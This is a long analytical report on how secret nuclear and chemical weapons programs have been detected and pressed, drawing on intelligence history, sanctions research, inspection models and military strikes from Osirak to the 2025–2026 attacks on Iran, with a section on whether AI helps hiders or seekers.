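People inside the programs mattered more than any other source. A defector, a chemist, an exile group, or documents and photographs from inside supplied the first solid evidence in five of the twelve cases, and insiders also helped expose Iraq and Libya. Purchases abroad revealed North Korea's and Libya's centrifuges. Inspectors made the first discovery only once, in North Korea. Satellites helped confirm several cases, but none began with satellite evidence alone. This count is rough because intelligence services rarely publish their sources, and the exiles who named Natanz may have been passing on what a foreign service had seen.

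The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), written by a panel of American scientists, likewise concluded that a leak is the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, and detectors can pick up radiation from even unshielded warheads only within about 100 metres. The panel suggested that treaties should oblige states to ban their citizens from secret weapons work, require them to report it, and protect those who report it. No government could then be sure that its staff would stay silent.

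### When a government knows and keeps quiet

One government often discovered a program years before anyone else did. Britain knew about Libya's purchases and the Soviet biological program roughly three years before the public did. Iran's lag is even harder to determine because, as the National Academies panel notes, evidence of a secret centrifuge program began to reach the public as early as 1995. Counting from that year shortens the lag from 17 years to ten.

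The date that counts as discovery depends on how the knowledge will be used. A government can use secret knowledge to block shipments or recruit a spy, but a treaty's other members can't act on it until someone shares it with them.

The panel's review of American intelligence shows how much the choice matters. It covers programs from the Soviet Union's in the 1940s to Libya's, and concludes that in every known case American agencies noticed the effort fairly early and well before there was a bomb. They photographed Israel's Dimona reactor under construction in the late 1950s and knew about Pakistan's effort by the mid-1970s. In 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that a Soviet satellite had spotted an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside the NPT at the time, and all three went on to build bombs.

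The panel's standard for success is low, though. It counts Iraq as a success because people had suspected its program since the late 1970s and aircraft destroyed key sites in 1991, even though nobody then knew that the plant at Tarmiya was for enriching uranium. The Syrian reactor came to light two years after the panel wrote. The Bush administration was "blindsided" when Israel showed it the evidence, according to the Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group that is critical of intelligence on nuclear programs.

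### Do intelligence agencies guess too high or too low?

It is easier to detect a weapons program than to judge how far along it is. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant two years before the country's first test in 1964, but expected the plant to take another three years to start up.

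The political scientist Alexander Montgomery thinks the usual mistake is to overestimate a country's weapons program. He studied American assessments of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that Montgomery found overestimates in nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thinks many of the errors arose because analysts' conclusions tended to follow their government's existing policy. An earlier conference paper on the same question, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes both overestimates and underestimates.

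Later evidence weakened Montgomery's main example. He argued in 2010 that warnings about North Korean enrichment had become more dire as relations worsened, and that the evidence for a developed program was thin. That November, North Korea showed Hecker its centrifuge hall. The warnings may still have followed policy, but they were closer to the truth than they had seemed a few months earlier. Any count of overestimates can therefore change as new evidence emerges.

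Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German assessments from the Cold War and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He reported in Good Authority, a political science website, that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

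The two researchers probably disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery counted countries, so one badly wrong estimate could put a country on his list. Bollfrass counted estimates, and a high score is easier to get if many of them concern countries that were doing nothing suspicious. He doesn't give that number in the article. Neither figure measures the chance that an agency will notice a new secret plant.

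Bollfrass also found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, even though inspectors checked only declared sites. He suggests that their presence makes secret work harder to hide. Inspectors made only one of the first discoveries in the table, but that count is therefore a poor measure of their value. He also found that agencies did worse on programs that imported a lot, which is surprising because imports should leave a trail. Agencies tracked Khan's purchases but still underestimated Pakistan's program.

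*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines what American, British and West German agencies believed about India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It finds that the agencies did not generally exaggerate, except when analysts expected an arms race. More information about a government's intentions did not reliably improve the estimates. In 1969 British analysts promised their ministers at least six months' warning of a full-scale Indian test, though they acknowledged that India might prepare a demonstration in secret. India exploded its first device in 1974 without any warning from the analysts. They had tracked India's capability fairly well, but for much of that time India had not decided what it intended to do.

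### What could stay hidden

The National Academies panel tried to work out how much a state could hide from the best realistic inspections. The answer depends mostly on whether the state has to make new bomb material or can hide some it already has.

A reactor that could supply ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which satellites can detect in infrared. A centrifuge plant that could supply ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year would need roughly 10,000 machines. They would fit into about 10,000 square metres and use about 300 kilowatts of electricity, less than an eight-hundredth of the reactor's heat output. Many ordinary factories and office buildings are as big and use as much power.

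Centrifuge plants also leak very little. A plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year might release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it a year. In 1999 an IAEA expert group considered a network of 26 air-sampling stations covering the parts of a million-square-kilometre area of the Middle East where a secret plant was plausible. The network would probably detect a small plant that separated plutonium, because such plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to contain. It would detect a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of the area. Swabs would reveal a centrifuge plant, but only after somebody had told inspectors which building to visit.

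A covert program's main risk of exposure comes from the people who work on it. South Africa's bomb program employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime and no more than 300 at once, not counting those in uranium mining and enrichment. The panel thought that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people for a secret program, and that one of them might talk. It therefore judged that a program that had to make its own material "very likely would not escape early detection".

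Material that a state already has is harder to track, because inspectors can't know exactly how much it made decades ago. The panel put the uncertainty at no less than 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium. But a state can't safely hide that whole amount. Suppose a state has 100 tonnes and inspectors can estimate its stock to within 2 tonnes either way at 95% confidence. If it leaves 0.4 tonnes out of its declaration, the declared figure will fall within the inspectors' range 94% of the time. If it leaves out the full 2 tonnes, the figure will fall within the range only about half the time.

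A cautious cheat can therefore hide a stock equal to about a fifth of the uncertainty in the accounting. The panel estimated this as several hundred weapons for Russia or the United States, one or two dozen for Britain, France or China, and one or two for India, Israel or Pakistan. These estimates cover accounting alone, so a spy or a carelessly handled document could still expose the stock. Even so, the panel thought a large hidden stock would remain possible for many years and perhaps several decades.

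South Africa was the best test of this kind of accounting, because its government wanted to prove that it had given everything up. IAEA inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output from its original records, and their total matched the declaration to within 25 kg, or about 5%. The IAEA counts 25 kg as one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, and South Africa had built six.

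### How much can a handful of cases prove?

Baker also reviewed the inspection systems for treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian weapons and for nuclear test bans. As with the Additional Protocol, the strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, but there were at most a few known attempts to cheat. The one known attempt under the Additional Protocol is Iran's. Under the weapons treaties, the only candidate is Washington's charge, made 26 years after one of them took effect, that Russia had secretly developed and tested a banned missile. Nobody has clearly broken a test ban, but the international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

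The Iranian case is weaker evidence than it seems, because Israeli intelligence had pointed inspectors to the sites, and work at most of them had ended years earlier. Baker himself calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret programs. No government is known to have tried to build a hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying the protocol.

A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence that a detection system is reliable. Suppose a system has caught three attempts out of three. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of being missed, the chance of catching all three is (1 − *p*)³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.63. So at 95% confidence, this record is compatible with a system that misses up to 63% of attempts. The limit is 95% after a single catch and 26% after ten straight catches, and it takes 59 straight catches to bring it below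 5%.

There won't be anywhere near 59 attempts. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the NPT as non-nuclear members, and several did so before the stronger inspections existed. The case for those inspections has to rest mainly on what a swab can detect, where inspectors can go, and how many people a secret plant needs. The inspections' short record doesn't contradict that case but adds little support.

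If outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret program that violates a ban, the program has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying hidden for five years and a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten. The chance falls to 50% after about six and a half years. The 10% assumption is plausible, since the typical lags in the table correspond to a yearly chance of about 8 to 12%. To catch nine programs out of ten within five years, outsiders would need a yearly chance of about 37%.

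The real chance of detection changes as a program grows. It is low while a few scientists do theoretical work, rises when the state starts buying equipment and constructing buildings, and may fall again once the state only has to guard a stockpile. This makes enrichment plants easier to find, since they have to be built and equipped, and leftover chemical weapons easier to hide, since that stage is already over.

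### The programs nobody found

The table can only include programs that somebody discovered, so it makes detection look more common and faster than it is. A program that began in 2015 and takes 17 years to come to light, as Iran's centrifuges did, will not appear until 2032. Programs that a government started and quietly ended may never appear.

Baker gives two reasons to think there are few undiscovered nuclear programs. States often want the bomb for deterrence or prestige, and a secret weapon provides little of either, so most that succeed soon let the world know. Israel and South Africa were the two exceptions. New leaders also have reasons to reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, South Africa and Yugoslavia. Both arguments are persuasive for finished arsenals but weaker for a state that stops just short of a bomb. The prestige argument hardly applies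 to chemical weapons, which almost no government will admit to having.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts plants rather than programs. It lists 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that states began building between 1939 and 2012. Thirty-one countries built at least one, and only ten of them went on to make nuclear weapons. Twenty-one of the 31 built at least one plant in secret, and arguably all 21 had a weapons program. A later version, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), extends the list to 253 plants.

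Secrecy was therefore normal for countries that wanted a bomb. But the data record when each plant was built and ran, not when outsiders learned of it, so they can't be used to work out how long detection took. Fuhrmann and Tkach required at least two independent sources for each plant. They accept that some plants may remain secret, and think these are most likely recent ones in countries already under suspicion.

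### Will AI help the hiders or the seekers?

All these lags come from a time when hiding a nuclear program required many specialists and a great deal of foreign equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) asks whether AI could change that. A language model might replace some of the experts a weapons program needs, and 3D printers might make centrifuge parts that a state would otherwise import. But software can already search satellite images and trade records for suspicious patterns, and inspectors are starting to use it.

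Their mathematical model of this race gives the hiders' technology a score of 20 today and the seekers' a score of 50. When the two scores are equal, a secret program has slightly more than a 50% chance of being discovered. That chance falls quickly as the hiders pull ahead, but never below 10%.

The hiders' score grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of uranium. The score initially doubles about every 36 months if AI progress levels off, every 25 months if progress continues steadily, and every seven months if progress keeps the fastest pace that researchers had measured by 2025. The seekers' score rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. By default it rises by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. In a crash program, or "moonshot", it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points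 in years one, three and six, and detection also becomes more sensitive to each point of advantage.

Allison and Herzog assume that each of roughly ten technically capable states has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program, which works out to about one program every twenty years. As a check, they count four serious secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives nearly the assumed rate. In another version, up to four times as many states try once the hiders are well ahead. The results are the expected number of undetected programs in ten years.

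| AI progress | Normal detection | Normal detection, more states tempted | Crash program | Crash program, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.17 | 0.17 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Continues steadily | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Very fast | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

In the worst case, the expected number of programs that succeed unseen is 1.44, which gives a 76% chance of at least one. Better detection helps most when governments pay for it early. When the hiders' technology is improving quickly, making a detection improvement two years sooner helps more than making it twice as large. If AI progresses very fast, detection alone can't keep up, so Allison and Herzog favor limiting the technology, for example by controlling who can obtain powerful models, or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

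They present the model as a way to structure the debate, not a forecast, and its absolute numbers deserve little weight. At the starting difference of −30, its formula gives a secret program essentially no chance of escaping detection. The model also treats a program as either caught or not caught, with no delay before detection, whereas historically even programs that outsiders eventually found often ran for years. If detection is much weaker today than the model assumes, the present risk is higher and AI has less room to increase it.

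The ranking of the scenarios is more useful, but it also depends on a modeling choice. The hiders' ceiling is 120 points, far above the 82 that the seekers reach even with a crash program, so the hiders always overtake the seekers eventually unless governments keep improving detection. In the slowest scenario, the crash program keeps the seekers ahead for the full decade that the model covers. If the same equations are extended, the hiders take the lead about four months after the decade ends.

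Not everyone expects AI to help hiders this much. Montgomery doubts that states will find it easy to fit new technologies into nuclear programs, because earlier ones demanded hands-on skill and competent institutions that many governments lacked. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different, since businesses are already spreading the tools and the expertise to use them. They may be right about design work, but design was already the easiest part to conceal. A state would still have to obtain uranium and run a plant. AI would probably help it most by reducing the number of specialists it had to trust, because insiders have exposed more secret programs than anyone else.

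## Has pressure short of force stopped programs once they were found?

Taiwan and South Korea started work on nuclear weapons and gave it up after the United States, their main protector, threatened to withdraw support they could not do without. Governments that did not depend on the United States have been much harder to pressure into stopping.

Governments have several ways to press a state without attacking it. Sanctions cut its trade and income, in the hope that its leaders will decide the program costs too much or will run out of money for it. Refusing exports doesn't change what the leaders want, but it slows the work, and a state that buys its reactor fuel abroad may also lose electricity. An ally can threaten to withdraw its protection, which would leave the state less safe than before it started the program. It can also offer a firmer guarantee, so that the state has less need of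 a bomb. In a bargain, the state stops work and lets inspectors in, in return for fuel, aid or relief from sanctions. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how, after India's test in 1974, both superpowers used their alliances to make countries that wanted protection go without the bomb.

### Taiwan

China tested its first bomb in 1964. Two years later Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, began a secret nuclear project under the defense ministry. It relied on a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's test. Taiwan still needed a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and the United States could watch for its repeated attempts to get one.

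*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces the dispute through declassified cables. In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister said his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. By the summer of 1976 American embassies were reporting that Taiwan was negotiating for one again. The American ambassador formally protested in early September, and within days Taiwan promised to do no more work on reprocessing. Four months later its nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch company about the same technology.

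Early in 1977 an inspector, most likely from the IAEA, found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan go well beyond promises about single projects by suspending the reactor, handing over its plutonium and ending all work that could lead to bomb material. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could have separated small amounts of plutonium and stopped the reactor, telling most of the staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance. The reactor was due to restart under new conditions in 1978. That summer an American team found signs of secret enrichment research at a military institute, and Washington protested again. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had succeeded his father, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

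The 1977 agreement was ambiguous, and in the 1980s Taiwan tried again. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* says that Taiwan wanted the ability to build a bomb at short notice and did not plan to test one. In 1985 a powerful general ordered the nuclear institute to be able to build a weapon within three to six months, because the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack no longer than that. Taiwan was also building a secret plutonium plant.

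Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was an informant for the United States. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that from 1984 he met a CIA officer in safe houses every few months and photographed documents. In January 1988 the CIA moved him and his family to the United States. American officials thought his information was specific enough to give him away, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Chiang Ching-kuo died that same month, and the Americans pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, with evidence he could not deny. Taiwan shut the reactor and filled the unfinished plant with concrete, and the main steps took less than a year.

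The institute concludes that a state may give up a weapons program even if its security problem remains unsolved. Taiwan gave in to American pressure even though China still threatened it. But it bought its reactor fuel and many of its weapons from the United States, so by refusing, it could have lost electricity and weapons it needed for its defense. The institute recommends similar pressure on Iran and North Korea, neither of which depends on American supplies, though it accepts that few countries are as exposed as Taiwan was.

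### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration told President Park Chung Hee that it would withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea. American protection seemed to be weakening, and Park set up a secret weapons program. He planned to get plutonium with a reprocessing plant from France.

After India's test, American officials looked harder at orders of this kind and worked out what Park's was for. They warned South Korea that it was risking American loans for its next power reactor and its whole security relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Some weapons work seems to have continued until Park's assassination in 1979. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops, which revived South Korean talk of a bomb, and he later suspended the plan.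 Threatening to leave an ally worked on Park, but it is risky because actual withdrawals had given him his reason to want the bomb.

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Its Additional Protocol, in force since that February, obliged it to declare such research. The scientists had made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77%, far above anything Iran's centrifuges had then produced. South Korea also admitted to separating less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. Inspectors had found traces of that work in swabs in 1997. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

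In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern about South Korea but did not find it non-compliant or report it to the Security Council. Ten months later the board found Iran non-compliant. The cases differed greatly, since Iran had hidden a whole centrifuge program. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments also judge a violator partly by the other treaties and organizations it has joined, which they take as signs of its intentions and of whether punishment would work. That would favor South Korea, an American ally with a good record elsewhere.

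### The sanctions nobody had to impose

The best-known nuclear sanctions, on North Korea and Iran, did not end either program. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that such cases give a misleading picture. He argues that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred other states from starting programs but have failed to stop those already under way.

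Sanctions can have a poor record even when the threat of them works, because the threat deters the states most vulnerable to them from starting a program. Suppose that 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection, expect sanctions and drop the idea. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and none gives in. Sanctions would have failed in all five cases where they were imposed, although the threat had stopped 15 of the 20 governments. Miller finds this pattern in data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2001 and his own list of American sanctions episodes. States that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a program once the threat was credible, and the states that still tried were mostly isolated ones with little to lose.

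In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) extends the argument to power reactors. He finds that countries with nuclear energy programs have been no more likely than others to seek the bomb, because the programs attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Taiwan's case fits this explanation well.

One weakness of Miller's account is that nobody can observe deterrence directly, and a government that never started a program may never have wanted a bomb. A country that depends on the United States for security also has less need of a bomb because it has American protection, so Miller's measure of dependence may partly capture reassurance. Export controls tightened and NPT membership grew in the same years, so the timing is consistent with these explanations as well as with Miller's.

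The threat of sanctions also has to hold when other priorities compete with it. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment program, then restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Washington needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan went on to build the bomb. Julia MacDonald found Miller's case for the role of sanctions "convincing" in a roundtable on his later book, published by ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security. Another ISSF contributor doubted that American policy could stay steady when each party is tempted to undo the other's deals, as Trump did with Iran. Miller (2019) takes up that problem, recommending that governments make sanctions relief prompt and large enough to notice, offer export credits to firms that return, and sometimes lift sanctions imposed for unrelated reasons.

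### Why bargains with inspectors are rare

A state that gives in to pressure still has to show that it has stopped, and the inspections this requires can be dangerous for it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put this into a model. One state could arm in secret, and the other offers it a reward for not doing so. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep its word if

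[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which limits the size of the reward. *G* is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as τ is at least a third. At 20%, τ has to be at least about 88%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

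Inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where a country's defenses are weak, so the two sides can't always make a deal hold by adding more monitoring. If one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realized it could not accept this on its own territory. The two sides agreed on a treaty in 1987, after American negotiators narrowed their demand to inspections at a single production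 plant, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. In the third case, Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept inspectors away from the people who guarded him.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending was due to the problem with inspections. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) points out that rivals must first be willing to negotiate. Washington wanted Saddam gone, so even inspections that were safer for him might not have led to a deal. The model does help explain Taiwan, which could let American teams into its laboratories because the United States was also defending it.

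Coe and Vaynman suggest that better satellites would help by reducing the need for inspectors. They also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. But the inspected state would have to trust that no spies had joined the inspectorate, and the CIA had penetrated the UN teams in Iraq.

### How long the formal response took

The table shows how long each step took once the IAEA's board had found a breach.

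| State | Board found a breach | Reported to the Council | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | At once | Condemned Iraq in August 1991; sanctions over Kuwait were already in force |
| North Korea | April 1993 | At once | Called on it to comply in May 1993; first sanctions in October 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 | At once, for information only | Imposed no penalty |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006; first sanctions in December 2006 |
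| Syria (reactor) | June 2011 | At once | Nothing |

Only Iran faced new UN sanctions within two years of a finding, and those took 15 months. Much of the delay in responding to violations came before the IAEA board voted. The board acted on North Korea about nine months after samples first contradicted its declaration, on Iran three years after exiles named Natanz, and on Syria almost four years after Israel bombed the reactor. By contrast, Taiwan responded to the American protest of September 1976 with a promise in about three days, but broke it within months.

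The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran made sure that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in late September. Russia and China refuse to recognize them.

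### When pressure has worked

Researchers usually credit success to some mix of four conditions: the state depends on whoever is pressing it, the great powers agree, the state gets an offer worth taking and the other side honors it, and the program is found before the weapon or its material is ready. The scores below are rough.

| Case | Dependent | Great powers agreed | Offer made and kept | Found in time | Program ended |
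|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1988 |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libya (nuclear) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq (nuclear, after 1991) | No | Yes, at first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | No | Yes, until 2018 | No | Yes | No |
| North Korea | No | No | No | No | No |
| Syria (chemical) | No | No | Yes | No | No |

In six of the seven cases, pressure stopped the program if the great powers agreed and failed if they didn't. Early discovery matches the outcome in the same six cases. Iran is the exception to both patterns. The powers worked together on Iran for over a decade and knew about the Natanz enrichment plant before it began operating, but they only got Iran to limit its enrichment for a few years.

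Dependence on the United States fits the outcome in five cases. The exceptions are Libya and Iraq, which ended their nuclear programs without relying on the United States for anything they couldn't replace. A credible offer of something the state wanted also fits the outcome in five cases, with Iraq and Syria as the exceptions. Iraq disarmed although it had little reason to believe that sanctions would end. Syria kept some of its chemical weapons even though it got what it wanted in 2013, which was to avoid American air strikes.

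Seven cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, especially since all four were present only in Taiwan and South Korea, both American allies. Of the other five, only Libya gave up its nuclear program without first losing a war, and it negotiated the terms while American troops were occupying Iraq.

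## Have military strikes stopped programs, and what did they cost inspectors?

Bombing worked best against Syria, where Israel destroyed a secret reactor in 2007 and nobody has since found a sign of a replacement. Attacks on Iraq and Iran wrecked expensive equipment, but Iraq responded with a larger secret program, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

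| Attack | What the attackers knew | What they destroyed | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A declared reactor under inspection | The reactor, before it started up | Began enriching uranium in secret |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor, from photographs taken inside | The reactor, before it started up | Cleared the ruins and denied everything |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009 to 2010 | The workings of a declared plant | About 1,000 centrifuges | Replaced them within months |
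| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Three enrichment plants under inspection and a fourth just declared | Most of its known enrichment capacity | Barred inspectors from the bombed sites |

### Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor that Iraq bought from France and was building at Tuwaitha. Israel's government expected Iraq to make plutonium in it. Iranian aircraft attacked the site in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Israeli attack.

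Historians still argue about what the strike achieved. The Israeli view is that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 article that the attack led Iraq to start a weapons program. In her account, Iraqi scientists had been drifting toward a weapons option without a clear order or an organized project. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to run the enrichment effort. She accepts that the strike also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

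The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki used recordings captured after the 2003 invasion to show that Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981. He told his officials that it would hold Israel back while Arab armies fought a conventional war. Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor probably led him to fund a bomb program he already wanted.

The strike on Osirak delayed Iraq's weapons program only if Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced vary widely, and Iraq would have had to make it with French technicians on site and inspectors visiting. Former inspectors doubted that the IAEA would have noticed, but the reactor's location was known. The enrichment program that followed stayed hidden until 1991, though it had not made a useful amount of bomb material by then.

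### Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but didn't know its purpose until the spring of 2007, when Israel showed them photographs taken inside. They concluded that it was a plutonium-producing reactor, similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon and built with North Korean help.

They were less sure that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for separating the plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore turned down an Israeli request to bomb the reactor and suggested exposing it and going to the IAEA. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before it started operating.

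Neither government had told the IAEA. The Stimson Center describes the reactor as undetected until its destruction, but that is true only of inspectors. Syria bulldozed the site within weeks and put up another building. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, and in June Syria let inspectors visit once. They found particles of man-made uranium, but Syria refused further access, and the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency at the time of the strike, complained that governments had withheld information that inspectors could have checked while the reactor was still standing.

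Inspectors therefore lost the best evidence. A reactor of that type needs about 50 tonnes of uranium fuel, and the inquiry after the strike didn't establish where Syria's fuel came from or where it went.

The attack did stop the program, though. The program seems to have depended entirely on one building that Syria needed foreigners to build. North Korea did not build another, and from 2011 the Syrian government was fighting a civil war. Israel also refused to confirm the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Bashar al-Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened and avoid retaliating.

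### Stuxnet

In 2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm designed to break the centrifuges at Natanz. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted to creating it, but American officials told journalists that the two countries had made it together.

Stuxnet took control of the industrial computers that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. The worm sped up the rotors from their normal rate of about 1,064 turns a second to about 1,410, near the speed at which they break, and weeks later slowed them almost to a stop. Meanwhile it replayed old readings, so the operators saw nothing unusual.

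Inspectors provided the best evidence of the damage. Their reports show that Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security matched this number to the code of the Stuxnet worm and thought the worm was the likely cause. Iran's early centrifuges also often broke on their own, so the worm may not have destroyed all 1,000.

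Estimates of the time gained differ more. Obama administration officials estimated 18 months to two years, according to The New York Times. In 2013, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence for any serious delay inconclusive and suggested that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. Her doubts seem justified, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its monthly output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. The evidence better supports a delay of a few months than one of two years.

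Unlike the bombings, Stuxnet cost inspectors almost nothing. Iran kept letting them into Natanz, which is why outsiders can estimate the losses at all.

### The strikes of June 2025

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that morning and they have never seen the plant.

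The United States joined Israel's attacks on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and Israel's attacks continued until 24 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. President Trump said the program was "obliterated". An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, leaked within days, put the delay at months, and a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Nobody has been able to check these estimates inside the plants.

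The IAEA stopped its checks in Iran when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency replied that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. This account comes from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

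Diplomacy restored some access for a while. In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By 19 November, Grossi told the agency's board, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not hit (IAEA 2025). On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

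### The war of 2026

In February 2026 the agency asked to see the new Isfahan plant. In satellite images, it had also noticed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex there, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran refused access, saying illegal attacks had targeted the complex. Grossi was advising American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva that month.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped its inspections once more. Satellite images showed damage at several nuclear sites. The damage was severe at Khondab, where an attack on 29 March hit the plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the conflict has not formally ended.

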